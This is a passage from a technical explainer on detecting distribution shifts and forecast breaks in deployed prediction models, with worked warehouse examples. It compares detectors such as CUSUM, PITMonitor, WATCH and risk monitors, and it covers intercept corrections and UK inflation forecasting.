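The gambler who starts on day 100 receives 1/10,100 of a unit and must multiply it by 202,000 to reach 20. At 29% a day this would take 48 days. But each new PIT joins the set that later PITs are ranked against, so high ranks gradually become less common again, even though demand stays high. By day 150, about a third of the PITs in the comparison come from after the jump. With this effect included, a gambler who always chose the best split between the two halves would need about 75 days. PITMonitor could take longer because it has to learn its bets as it goes, though its finer bins can also extract more evidence.

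Much of this delay comes from the strong guarantee. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) describes an e-detector as a sum of e-processes that start on successive days, without giving later ones smaller shares. The e-detector's guarantee is on the average run length. To match the standard CUSUM's 938 days, the gambler who starts on day 100 only has to turn one unit into 938, which takes about 33 days in the same calculation.

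Betting on ranks comes from conformal test martingales, which can be applied to many kinds of data besides PITs. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) consider them promising for monitoring deployed AI systems, but propose a weighted version because existing methods could monitor only a limited range of hypotheses and alarm criteria.

Ram and Ramdas give a lower bound on the delay of any detector when the old distribution could be any member of some set. For a required run length γ, the delay must grow at least as fast as log γ divided by the smallest KL divergence between the new distribution and a member of that set. They also construct a detector that reaches this limit as γ grows, for bounded observations whose mean was at most some value before the change and is higher afterwards. The warehouse's interval misses fit this case because each day counts as 0 or 1 and the mean should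 be at most 0.1. After the jump, the smallest divergence is 0.108 a day, compared with 0.5 for the errors themselves under known normal distributions. At a run length of 938 days, the leading term of the delay is therefore 63 days instead of 13.7. Most of the difference comes from reducing each error to a hit or a miss.

### A benchmark of 10,000 streams

Farran compared PITMonitor with the seven detectors in river, another Python library, on artificial data. Besides ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley, the seven included three that monitor error rates (EDDM, HDDM-A and HDDM-W) and KSWIN, which compares the distribution of recent values with that of older ones. Farran trained a neural network to forecast an outcome from several inputs, then ran each detector on 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor had a false-alarm limit of 5%, and the other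 detectors ran at their default settings.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Mean delay, abrupt change | Mean delay, gradual change | Mean delay, local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| HDDM-A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| HDDM-W | 90.5% | 15 | 46 | 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 344 | 562 | 1,759 |
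| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 172 | 656 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

Each detector stopped at its first alarm, and the delays are averaged only over streams in which that alarm came after the change. Page-Hinkley's average delay of one observation therefore comes from about 40 of the 10,000 streams. PITMonitor and ADWIN detected the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. This held even in the local scenario, where the change affected part of the input space and spread in three steps. In that scenario, HDDM-A detected the change in 52.5% of streams and DDM in 22%.

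On these data ADWIN had fewer false alarms and a shorter delay than PITMonitor, although only PITMonitor has a guarantee for the whole stream. That guarantee has to hold for every stable distribution and any length of time, which makes PITMonitor slower to detect changes even on streams that don't need the protection. ADWIN's 0.9% chance of a false alarm is a precise estimate for 2,500 observations of this kind. If its false alarms continued at the same rate, the chance of one would reach 5% after about 14,000 observations. That would take four hours with one forecast per second but 39 years with daily forecasts, so the warehouse would have little reason to prefer PITMonitor for its guarantee.

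The changes in the benchmark also seem to be large. Before the change, the network explains 96% of the variation in the outcome, so its normal errors are small and a change in the relation makes them many times larger. By default, river's ADWIN checks for a change only every 32nd observation. The first check after the change comes at observation 2,528, so a mean delay of 27 suggests that ADWIN detected the change at that check in nearly every stream. Even the "gradual" change begins abruptly, because half the observations come from the new process as soon as the change starts.

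PITMonitor's results for a moderate shift after a long stable period could be much worse. Farran derives its expected multiplier n observations after a change. If the earlier ranks were evenly spread, it is

1 + n/(B + m + n) × (strength of the shift)

where B is the number of bins and m the number of observations before the change. With 100 bins and 2,500 stable observations, the fraction is only 3% after 77 new ones. The strength of the warehouse's jump is at most 1.7 on this scale, which gives an expected multiplier of 1.05. Farran warns that after a long stable period the evidence in the ranks can fade before PITMonitor raises an alarm, and suggests fewer bins or resetting the counts from time to time.

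The false-alarm rates above 90% reflect the detectors' settings more than the methods. Page-Hinkley is a CUSUM, so an analyst can reduce its false alarms to any desired rate by raising the threshold. In scikit-multiflow, KSWIN (*skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN*) tests at the 0.5% level by default. If river's version does the same, 2,500 tests would give about 12 false rejections on average, which would explain its high false-alarm rate. The results are a useful warning against running a detector on its default settings. To compare the methods themselves, the benchmark would have to set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, as Dyer and colleagues did for control charts, and vary the size of the change.

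PITMonitor's guarantee also depends on stable, independent PITs before the change. Farran's artificial data met this condition by design, unlike the overlapping forecasts that caused false alarms for Han and colleagues. Because PITMonitor reacts to any change in the distribution of PITs, an improvement in calibration can also trigger an alarm. Farran recommends inspecting the PIT histogram after an alarm to see whether calibration has improved or worsened.

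PITMonitor also estimates the date of the change by finding the starting point after which the ranks look least uniform. The average error was 1.2 observations for the abrupt change and 6.8 for the gradual one, but 1,839 for the local change, where the estimate tended to fall in the last and strongest step.

### Taking the baseline from the forecast

For yes-or-no events, a calibrated forecast already states the distribution that a detector needs. Franck and colleagues build a CUSUM on this. The alternative hypothesis replaces each forecast probability x with

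g(x) = δx^γ / [δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ]

where δ multiplies the odds and γ makes the forecasts more or less extreme. With δ = 2 and γ = 1, the warehouse's forecast of a 31% chance that orders will exceed capacity becomes 47%. Each "yes" then adds log(0.47/0.31) = 0.42 to the CUSUM, and each "no" subtracts 0.27. After the jump on day 100, the true chance is 69%, so the sum rises by about 0.2 a day.

This chart needs a threshold that changes daily, because the evidence in each outcome depends on the forecast, which varies from day to day. Each day, the analyst simulates thousands of possible outcomes from the forecast probabilities and computes a CUSUM for each simulated history. The analyst sets the day's threshold so that a small share of the simulated histories, such as 0.5%, exceed it, then discards those histories and continues with the rest. This keeps the daily chance of a false alarm constant,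 provided there has been none so far. With a share of 0.5%, the average run length should be about 200 time points, and in simulations it was between 205 and 234. When the true odds were double the forecast odds, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 37 time points with one forecast per time point, and after 20 with three.

Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained the network without any images of aeroplanes or birds and recalibrated its probabilities. A chart for overconfident forecasts (γ = ½) raised no alarm during 8,000 images of familiar types, then raised one after 47 images of aeroplanes and birds. A chart for events that are more common than forecast also detected the change, but the charts for underconfident forecasts and for events that are less common than forecast did not. An analyst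 who doesn't know what kind of change to expect may therefore need several charts.

All the new images in the test arrived together, and the alarm would probably have taken longer if they had appeared occasionally among familiar ones. The chart also needs forecasts that are calibrated when monitoring begins. It quickly raised an alarm on the network's original scores, which were badly overconfident from the start, whereas PITMonitor tolerates miscalibration that stays the same. Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating and carrying on after an alarm, because it is important to find out why the forecasts went wrong.

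### Setting the threshold by cost

A 5% limit on false alarms is a convention that ignores the harm of missing a change, which matters most when data are scarce. Almost ten years after the Great Recession began, the Bank of England had only about 30 post-recession errors for each quarterly forecast, while standard tests for a change in average error need samples of at least 100 to work well. *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* (Chiu, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes choosing the significance level that minimises the expected loss from both kinds of mistake. It assumes that missing a break is as harmful as changing a model needlessly.

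In the simplest case, the test statistic is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 without a break and μ with one. The best cutoff c minimises

[1 − Φ(c)] + Φ(c − μ)

which is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss. The minimum is at c = μ/2. For a jump of 1 at the warehouse, n days of errors give μ = √n. The best significance level is therefore 31% after one day, 16% after four and 2.3% after sixteen. A fixed level of 5% is too strict when there are few data and too lenient when there are many.

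Chiu and colleagues applied a simulation-based version to the Bank's forecasts of 13 economic series. When they tested each series alone, most of the best levels were between 35% and 50%. A test at the 50% level raises a false alarm half the time when there is no break, and they acknowledge that such levels partly reflect how little information the data contain. When they instead tested whether a break in one series mattered for forecasts of GDP or inflation, many of the levels fell to between 5% and 30%, because the series move together and each provides evidence about the others.

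These levels also depend on adding the two error rates with equal weight, which treats a break as being as likely as no break. That assumption seems hard to defend. If only one period in twenty contains a break, the best level after four days at the warehouse drops from 16% to 0.7%. Chiu and colleagues use a rejection to prompt an analyst to investigate, and a high false-alarm rate may be acceptable for that purpose. But they test only once, at a break date fixed in advance. Repeating a test at the 40% level every quarter would soon cause a false alarm.

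The same reasoning can set the threshold of a running CUSUM. Suppose jumps of 1 come every 1,000 days on average, and each false alarm leads to a needless rebuild that does as much harm as ten days of biased forecasts. By Siegmund's formula, the total harm is lowest at a threshold of h = 6.7, which gives a false alarm about every 5,000 days and an average delay of 13.6 days. If the rebuild does only as much harm as one day of bias, the best threshold is 4.4, with a false alarm about every 510 days and an average delay of 9.1 days. The standard threshold of h = 5 is best when a rebuild does about as much harm as two days of bias.

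## Monitoring when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the forecast

A detector cannot use a forecast error until the outcome arrives, so its delay is the wait for outcomes plus the time to accumulate evidence. Suppose the warehouse also forecasts, for each day's orders, how many parcels customers will send back within 30 days. On day 100 it starts selling shoes from a new supplier whose sizes run small, and more parcels come back. The count for day 100's orders is complete on day 130, so a detector that needs ten errors raises its alarm on day 139. By then the warehouse has issued 40 forecasts from an outdated model. A detector that needed five errors would raise its alarm only five days earlier.

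How soon errors reveal a shift depends on which cases the shift affects as well as on the forecast horizon. If the warehouse forecasts total orders 30 days ahead and demand jumps on day 100, the forecast it made on day 70 misses the jump, so errors appear immediately. If the shift affects only cases that begin after it, such as new loans or newly discharged patients, errors appear only after the full horizon.

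Early signs of an outcome can shorten the wait. The warehouse could start collecting evidence after seven days instead of 30 by comparing the number of parcels returned in the first week with the usual first-week number. This works only if the timing of returns stays the same. A faster returns service would raise the first-week count without changing the total.

### Monitoring the inputs

Inputs arrive without delay, so many monitors compare recent inputs with the training data. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data differ more than chance would explain. Suppose temperatures at the warehouse averaged 15 degrees over the first 99 days, with a standard deviation of 5, and the latest ten days averaged 20. If the days were independent, the difference would be about three standard errors, and the test would detect a change. When there are many inputs, the analyst can instead train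 a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than guessing on cases it wasn't trained on, the two distributions differ.

Harmless changes set off many of these alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two well-separated groups, in which one group's share falls from 70% to 30%. Any test of the inputs would soon detect this change, but a model that could tell the groups apart before can still do so.

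Input monitors can also miss harmful changes, and a better test cannot fix this. Imagine two warehouses with the same calendar and the same weather. In one, nothing changes on day 100. In the other, mean demand jumps by 1. A monitor is any rule that decides from the inputs so far, perhaps with the help of random numbers, whether to raise an alarm. Since the inputs have the same joint distribution in both warehouses, for every day t

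P(alarm by day t, demand unchanged) = P(alarm by day t, demand higher)

If the monitor has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the unchanged warehouse, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting the jump in the other warehouse, regardless of the size of the jump or the amount of data. The same limit applies to monitors of the model's forecasts or stated confidence, because the model computes both from the inputs. The argument fails only if the shift changes the inputs, as it would if they included yesterday's orders.

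### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the loss itself. They require a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an outcome outside its prediction interval and 0 for one inside. The expected loss is called the risk. From old data, the analyst computes an upper bound U on the old risk. From new outcomes, the analyst computes a lower bound L_t on the new risk, one that stays valid however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor raises an alarm when

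L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the analyst is willing to tolerate. The proof that this limits false alarms is short. If both bounds hold and the new risk is within the tolerance, then L_t is at most the new risk, which is at most the old risk plus ε, which is at most U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires one of the bounds to fail. If each has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

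A loose bound on the old risk can keep the monitor from detecting a harmful shift. Suppose the warehouse's analyst tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points in the miss rate and has 99 days of old records with a miss rate of 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, adds 14 points to the old rate, and the tolerance adds another 5. The alarm level is then 29%, so the monitor would almost never detect the jump, which raises the miss rate only to 26%. A bound designed for hits and misses would lower the alarm level to about 23%. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found that monitors detected harmful shifts sooner when their bounds adapted to the variance of the losses.

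When the new data may keep drifting, their test tracks the running risk, the average expected loss since monitoring began. Like DDM's error rate, this average changes slowly after a long stable period. At the warehouse, the running miss rate takes about 45 days to exceed 15% if the jump follows 99 stable days, and about 455 days if it follows 1,000. One remedy is to start a new test every day, as in Lorden's argument. But if each test has a false-alarm limit of 5%, the guaranteed average run length is only 20 days. To guarantee 938 days, each test needs a limit of about 0.1%.

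Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their monitor on image classifiers. They applied several distortions to handwritten digits and tolerated a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. For photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently reduced coverage by more than the 5 points they allowed. A monitor of the inputs could have raised an alarm for all of these changes. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the more a shift raises the loss, the shorter the expected delay before a related detector flags it.

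### Adjusting for a change in the inputs

Prinster and colleagues' WATCH adjusts for changes in the inputs before testing for other changes. Like PITMonitor, it bets on ranks, here the rank of each new error among past errors. If hot days always had larger errors, a heatwave would produce many high ranks even if the relation between temperature and orders stayed the same. WATCH avoids this by weighting each past case in proportion to how common its inputs are now divided by how common they were before.

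A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones gives this ratio. If it was trained on equal numbers of each, the ratio equals the odds it assigns to an input being new. Suppose hot days used to make up 5% of days and now make up half. Each past hot day then gets a weight of 10, and every other past day 0.53. With these weights, large errors on hot days have ordinary ranks, and the bets stop making money. If the relation itself changes, the ranks remain unusual and the evidence grows. Weighting cannot help if the old data contain no hot days.

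WATCH also monitors the inputs alone, to trigger the weighting and help with diagnosis. If only the input monitor reacts, the shift is probably harmless. If only the error monitor reacts, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both react, the WATCH diagnosis is a change in the inputs too extreme to correct, but a milder input change combined with a concept shift would also make both react.

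Prinster and colleagues tested this on a US survey of medical spending, where the inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 test cases. Coverage of the ordinary prediction intervals rose above its 90% target, but an unweighted monitor still raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm and narrowed the intervals while keeping coverage on target. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed instead, WATCH raised an alarm and its input monitor stayed low, as expected from the argument about the two warehouses.

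They also compared detection delays for harmful changes in the relation. Every method in the first two columns had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and every method in the last two had an average run length of 20,000 observations:

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk monitor, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Risk monitor, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
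| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The risk monitor here applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to interval misses. Its large disadvantage under the 1% limit mostly disappears when both methods have a guaranteed run length. An unweighted version of WATCH was about as fast as the weighted one, so weighting helps by reducing needless alarms.

WATCH's guarantee holds only if each new observation does not depend on the order of past observations, though it may depend on their values. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction because their original theorem fails in an example with three observations. Autocorrelation is a problem for this method too, since demand in which busy days tend to follow busy days violates the condition.

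### A few true outcomes and many model-made ones

Sometimes outcomes are available but expensive. A company can ask people to check a chatbot's answers, for instance, but only a small share of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true outcomes with many that another model supplies. At each step there are n cases with true outcomes y and N cases without. A labelling model produces an outcome ỹ for every case. If f(x) is the monitored model's prediction and ℓ is the loss, the estimated risk is

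(η/N) Σ ℓ(f(x), ỹ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y) − (η/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), ỹ)

The first sum runs over the N cases without true outcomes, and the other two run over the n cases with them. The constant η determines how much the estimate relies on the labelling model.

For example, suppose people check 50 answers and find 40% wrong. The labelling model marks 28% of those answers and 30% of 1,000 others as wrong. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.42. The labelling model marks too few answers as wrong, but the subtraction removes this bias on average because the two terms containing η have the same expected value. The monitor then compares a lower bound on the running risk with an upper bound on the old risk, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

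The limit on false alarms holds however bad the labelling model is, provided that the loss is bounded, each step includes at least one true outcome, and η is chosen using only earlier data. The checked cases must also be a random sample of the same stream. If people checked only the answers that looked suspicious, the estimate would be too high. The method makes better use of scarce outcomes but doesn't reduce delays in receiving them.

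The value of η that minimises the variance is the covariance between the true and model-made losses, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the model-made losses. Suppose the true and model-made judgements each mark 30% of answers wrong and have a correlation of 0.8, and each step brings one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones. The best η is then 0.75, which cuts the variance by 60%. But a single estimate can range from −0.75 to 1.75 instead of from 0 to 1, which makes the lower bound looser.

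Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay that includes both effects. With a 20% chance that the lower bound fails and the best tuning for each method, the delay in this example falls only from 88 steps to 75 when the true error rate is 10 points above the alarm level. When the error rate is 2 points above, the delay falls from about 1,800 steps to about 930. The extra model-made outcomes therefore help most in detecting small increases in risk.

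The gains in their experiments were modest. In one test, they gradually added noise to the photographs that an image classifier received. The running risk crossed the tolerated level at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only true outcomes, and a monitor with no true outcomes raised no alarm. In a second test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its running risk crossed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for the monitor that used only true outcomes. With GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, the average alarm came at step 450, which is about a third less delay than with true outcomes alone. The total false-alarm limit in these experiments was 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen every delay.

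### Estimating errors before outcomes arrive

Without recent outcomes, any estimate of current accuracy must rely on assumptions about what has stayed the same. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They flag cases with a high predicted error and use old data to measure how often they flag cases wrongly. The share of cases flagged minus the share flagged wrongly cannot exceed the true share of large errors.

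Suppose 10% of the warehouse's old days had large errors, and the second model wrongly flagged 2% of days. If it now flags 20% of days, at least 18% should have large errors, well above the old rate. This assumes wrong flags are no more common than before, on average, which nobody can check without outcomes. If the second model associates heat with large errors but the forecasts for this summer's hot days are good, wrong flags will become more common and cause a false alarm.

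The second model doesn't have to be accurate. Amoukou and colleagues removed parts of the training data from four datasets so that the first model did badly on certain groups, then gradually brought those groups back. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but its flags caught 40% to 90% of the large errors. Usually, fewer than a quarter of the flags were wrong, although the figure reached 40% in some cases. The inputs could reveal these failures, but the jump on day 100 would still go undetected.

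Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, also use a record of faults in the data pipeline. Their main example is a music service that forecasts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls because people listen less, more of them will probably leave. If it falls because a software fault replaced some records with zeros, their behaviour hasn't changed. The inputs can look the same in both cases, but the effects on accuracy differ.

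Their method reproduces current conditions on old data with known outcomes. It introduces the recorded faults into the old inputs and weights the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults did not affect. The analyst then compares the model's forecasts from the altered data with the known outcomes. Suppose the warehouse's temperature feed gets stuck at 15 degrees. If orders rise by 100 per degree and temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, replacing every old temperature with 15 raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.25. The analyst learns how much error the fault adds, and how much repairing it would likely remove, without waiting for new outcomes.

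Mistaking a fault for a change in the population can make an estimate worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of leavers the model identifies. Weighting alone estimated the score to within 0.01 on average when they simulated a change in listening. When they simulated the software fault, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. Across their main experiments, reproducing both kinds of change generally gave the best estimates. With missing data in the subscriber forecasts, for example, this method had an average error of 3 percentage points in estimated accuracy, compared with 5 for weighting alone and 13 for assuming no change.

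In a twelve-week illustration where outcomes arrived after 37 days, the method was useful for choosing repairs. In week 6 a wrong payment code mattered most, even though another fault that mattered little affected many records. But the method missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled within a week. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. The method can only reproduce changes that someone has observed, and in the main experiments Leest and colleagues assumed that every simulated fault had been identified.

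### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even when outcomes arrive promptly, they can be misleading if people act on the forecast. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days if they get no follow-up appointment, and that an appointment halves the risk. Doctors respond by giving all 100 an appointment, so about 20 return. Comparing the forecast with the outcomes would then suggest that the model overestimated the risk by a factor of two. Researchers use the term "performativity" for a forecast's effect on the outcome it predicts.

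A simple response is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show why this can fail. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so the overall error rate among them says little about the rest, and it changes whenever doctors start to trust the model more or less. Comparing outcomes at the same predicted risk avoids this problem under either of two assumptions:

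- Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to what would happen without it.
- Doctors use information that the records lack, but the resulting bias at each level of predicted risk stays constant over time.

To see how a constant bias cancels, suppose 30% of all patients with a certain forecast would return without treatment. Doctors notice and treat the frailest, so only 20% of the untreated return, a bias of 10 points. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 28% and the bias stays the same, the risk for the whole group has risen to 38%. The monitor can detect this 8-point increase without knowing the size of the bias.

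Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM for this setting. In its simplest form, it adds up the differences between outcomes and predicted risks among untreated patients, and uses simulated outcomes to set the alarm threshold. When doctors relied heavily on the forecasts, they treated almost all high-risk patients, leaving few to monitor. This delayed the alarm substantially when the shift mainly affected those patients. Retraining the model also delayed alarms, which is another case of forecast recovery. After a large shift, the median alarm came 80 observations later than with a fixed model.

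They also applied the chart to past records of nausea after surgery at a San Francisco hospital. The model's training data ended in May 2019, and monitoring began that December. The sum started to rise in May 2020, but the chart didn't signal an alarm until late 2020. Possible causes include a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic.

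Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compare six designs for monitoring forecasts of hospital readmission. Four of them use predictive values, which are the share of patients classed as high-risk who return and the share classed as low-risk who do not. The other two check whether predicted risks are too extreme. Each design can use data from ordinary care, in which doctors decide who gets a follow-up appointment, or from care in which chance plays a known part in the decision. Their requirements differ:

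| What the design checks | Ordinary care | Randomised care |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | No hidden reasons for treatment; some chance of either option for every patient; a preliminary study of doctors' decisions | Some chance of either option for every patient |
| Predictive values in subgroups | As above, plus chosen subgroups and a threshold for each | As above, plus chosen subgroups and a threshold for each |
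| Overconfident risks in subgroups | No hidden reasons for treatment; chosen subgroups and a tolerance | Chosen subgroups and a tolerance |

The designs based on predictive values use weights to correct for unequal treatment. A patient who had a 20% chance of going without an appointment, and went without one, counts as five patients. With a 2% chance, the patient would count as 50, and a few such patients could dominate the result. This problem grows as the model improves, because doctors who trust it leave fewer high-risk patients without follow-up.

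Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of shift, limiting false alarms to 10% over 4,000 patients. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment detected the shift fastest when it affected everyone, but mainly because the monitor's measure of accuracy had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the designs that allowed for treatment, the checks for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect the shift.

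Randomisation sped up detection when the shift affected outcomes with an appointment, but slowed it when the shift affected outcomes without one, because ordinary care left more patients without an appointment than randomisation did. Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable for this hospital to run the overconfidence check on data from ordinary care. The model may need recalibration first, because an alarm could otherwise come from a small group whose predicted risks were wrong from the start.

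## Correcting the forecast after a break

After an alarm, the analyst can add a correction to the old forecast, switch to a simple forecast that follows the latest outcomes, re-estimate the model on recent data, let its coefficients change over time, or retrain it from scratch. Each option relies on the few observations made since the break, and the more the analyst estimates from them, the noisier the result.

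### When an intercept correction pays

Suppose that the errors after a break have mean δ and standard deviation σ, and that the analyst adds the average of m post-break errors to the next forecast. This removes the bias, but the average has a variance of σ²/m, which passes into the forecast. The mean squared error is therefore

σ²(1 + 1/m)

compared with σ² + δ² without a correction. The correction pays when δ² exceeds σ²/m. After the warehouse's jump, correcting by a single error only breaks even, at 2 either way, while correcting by the average of four gives 1.25 instead of 2. A rise of 2,000 orders justifies a correction after one day, but a rise of 250 needs more than 16 days of errors.

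Economic forecasters made such corrections long before anyone explained why they worked. Castle and colleagues recall that forecasters called them "add factors" or, disparagingly, "con adjustments". In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) gave a theoretical explanation. If the intercept changed once, before the forecast was made, adding the latest error at every step ahead gives unbiased forecasts. If nothing changed, the correction's only drawback is added variance. A correction based on four errors then raises the warehouse's mean squared error by 25%.

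That 25% holds only if the four errors are a fair sample, and errors that have just set off an alarm are not. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 usually raises a false alarm after a run of errors that happen to average about 1. Correcting by that average when no correction is needed would raise the mean squared error to about 2, as bad as leaving a real jump uncorrected. Small shifts are also overcorrected. If demand has risen by 0.25, the run that triggers the alarm averages about 0.75, and correcting by that much leaves the forecast 0.5 too high, twice the original bias. Waiting for a few new errors after the alarm avoids this but delays the correction by a few more days.

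Including errors from before the break biases the correction toward zero. If the analyst averages ten errors and only four came after the jump, the correction is 0.4 on average. The remaining bias of 0.6 brings the mean squared error to 1 + 0.1 + 0.36 = 1.46, which is higher than if the analyst had averaged only the four.

A partial correction can beat both a full correction and none. If the analyst multiplies the average error by w, the mean squared error is

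σ² + w²σ²/m + (1 − w)²δ²

which is lowest at w = mδ²/(mδ² + σ²). For the warehouse's jump, the best correction is half the error after one day and four fifths of the average after four days. The mean squared errors are then 1.5 and 1.2. The catch is that w depends on the size of the shift, which the analyst doesn't know.

How the correction is carried forward matters at longer horizons. After the jump, the autoregressive forecast with φ = 0.8 has a mean error of only 0.2 one day ahead, but 0.79 seven days ahead. Adding 0.2 at each of the seven steps removes the whole bias because each addition feeds into the later steps, and 0.2 × (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8⁶) = 0.79. Adding 0.2 only once, to the seven-day forecast, would leave a bias of 0.59. But carrying the correction through every step also multiplies its noise by 3.95, so it improves the forecast only if the correction is estimated from more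 than 25 errors. The break-even rule gives the same number for a shift of 0.2 at one day ahead.

### Outlier, shift or new trend: UK inflation

A single large error may be due to an outlier, such as a misrecorded figure, in which case the forecast should not be corrected. The next error helps distinguish an outlier from a lasting change. If a forecast is 1 too low and the model is left unchanged, the next error, ignoring noise, is about 0 after an outlier, about 1 after a location shift, and about 2 if the series has started on a steeper trend.

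Castle and colleagues built a procedure on this and applied it retrospectively to the UK inflation surge. They model the logarithm of consumer prices as a trend line with ten earlier shifts, fitted to monthly data from January 2010 to March 2021. When a one-month forecast fails badly, they add an impulse indicator, a variable that equals 1 in that month and 0 in all others. The indicator absorbs the error, so they can keep the old trend and test it again the next month. If the next forecast misses by even more in the same direction, they add a second indicator. They then try to replace both with a step, a new straight trend, or a new trend that flattens out logarithmically. If a replacement fits, it accounts for the errors, and the indicators are no longer statistically significant.

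The forecasts for April and May 2021 both failed, and a flattening trend replaced the two indicators. The same thing happened twice more within a year:

| First failed forecast | Replacement | Corrected forecasts run to | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Flattening trend | September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October 2021 | Straight trend | March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April 2022 | Flattening trend | September 2023 | 0.47% |

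The errors are percentages of the price level, roughly equivalent to percentage points of annual inflation. The last set of forecasts extended 16 months ahead, covering the peak in inflation in late 2022 and the first eight monthly falls. Castle and colleagues concede that the falls partly reflect how annual inflation is calculated, since it drops when a large price rise from the year before leaves the comparison. But predicting them still required an accurate price level.

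These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. They leave out the first failed month of each episode but include the second, whose outcome the researchers had already used to help choose the correction. Each set of forecasts also stops just before the next failed forecast, and the first correction lasted only until October 2021. The researchers also worked with hindsight and used some judgement to decide when each new trend began. Still, the same model without corrections forecast very poorly throughout.

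Castle and colleagues put the mean squared error after correcting for a new trend from one observation at about σ², but this omits the noise in that observation. The flattening trend grows in proportion to log 2, log 3 and so on, so the second month's correction is log 3/log 2 = 1.58 times the first month's error. With that noise included, the mean squared error is σ²(1 + 1.58²), or about 3.5σ². The correction still lowers the mean squared error if the true shift in the first month exceeds σ, the same threshold as for an intercept correction based on a single error.

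The inflation breaks were far above that point, and quick corrections were possible because the shocks were very large by the standards of the previous decade. In 10,000 simulated series, a change in the trend at least four times as large as the noise produced a significant indicator in the first period more than 90% of the time. At the warehouse, where the jump equals the noise, an indicator for day 100 would be significant at the 1% level only about 6% of the time.

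### Simple forecasts that follow the latest outcome

Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, notes that naive methods have often forecast better than large economic models. Many large models pull their forecasts towards a long-run level estimated from old data, even after that level has changed. A naive forecast that tomorrow will be like today is not pulled back towards the old level.

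The warehouse could forecast each day's orders as yesterday's orders plus the usual differences for the weekday and temperature. This forecast would miss the jump on day 100 but have no bias from day 101. Its mean squared error would be 2, both after the jump and on ordinary days, because yesterday's noise is added to today's. After a jump of 1, this is no better than the uncorrected model, so switching is worthwhile only for larger shifts. Switching also helps only with shifts that have already happened. Clements and Hendry show that a model of changes and a model with a long-run level have the same bias if the shift comes after the forecast is made.

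Modelling a break carefully can make forecasts worse. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a first-order autoregression to monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020. The model fitted the data badly but forecast the next 18 months well. Adding three impulse and four step indicators for the 2020 lockdowns made it fit closely but forecast very badly.

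They explain that an unmodelled shift pushes the estimated φ towards 1, so the autoregression comes close to predicting that next month will be like this month. The indicators removed this accidental protection. The indicators also modelled the shift only as a change in level, although the way one month's output depended on the last may also have changed. Their remedy lets each step indicator alter φ as well as the intercept.

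### How much old data to keep

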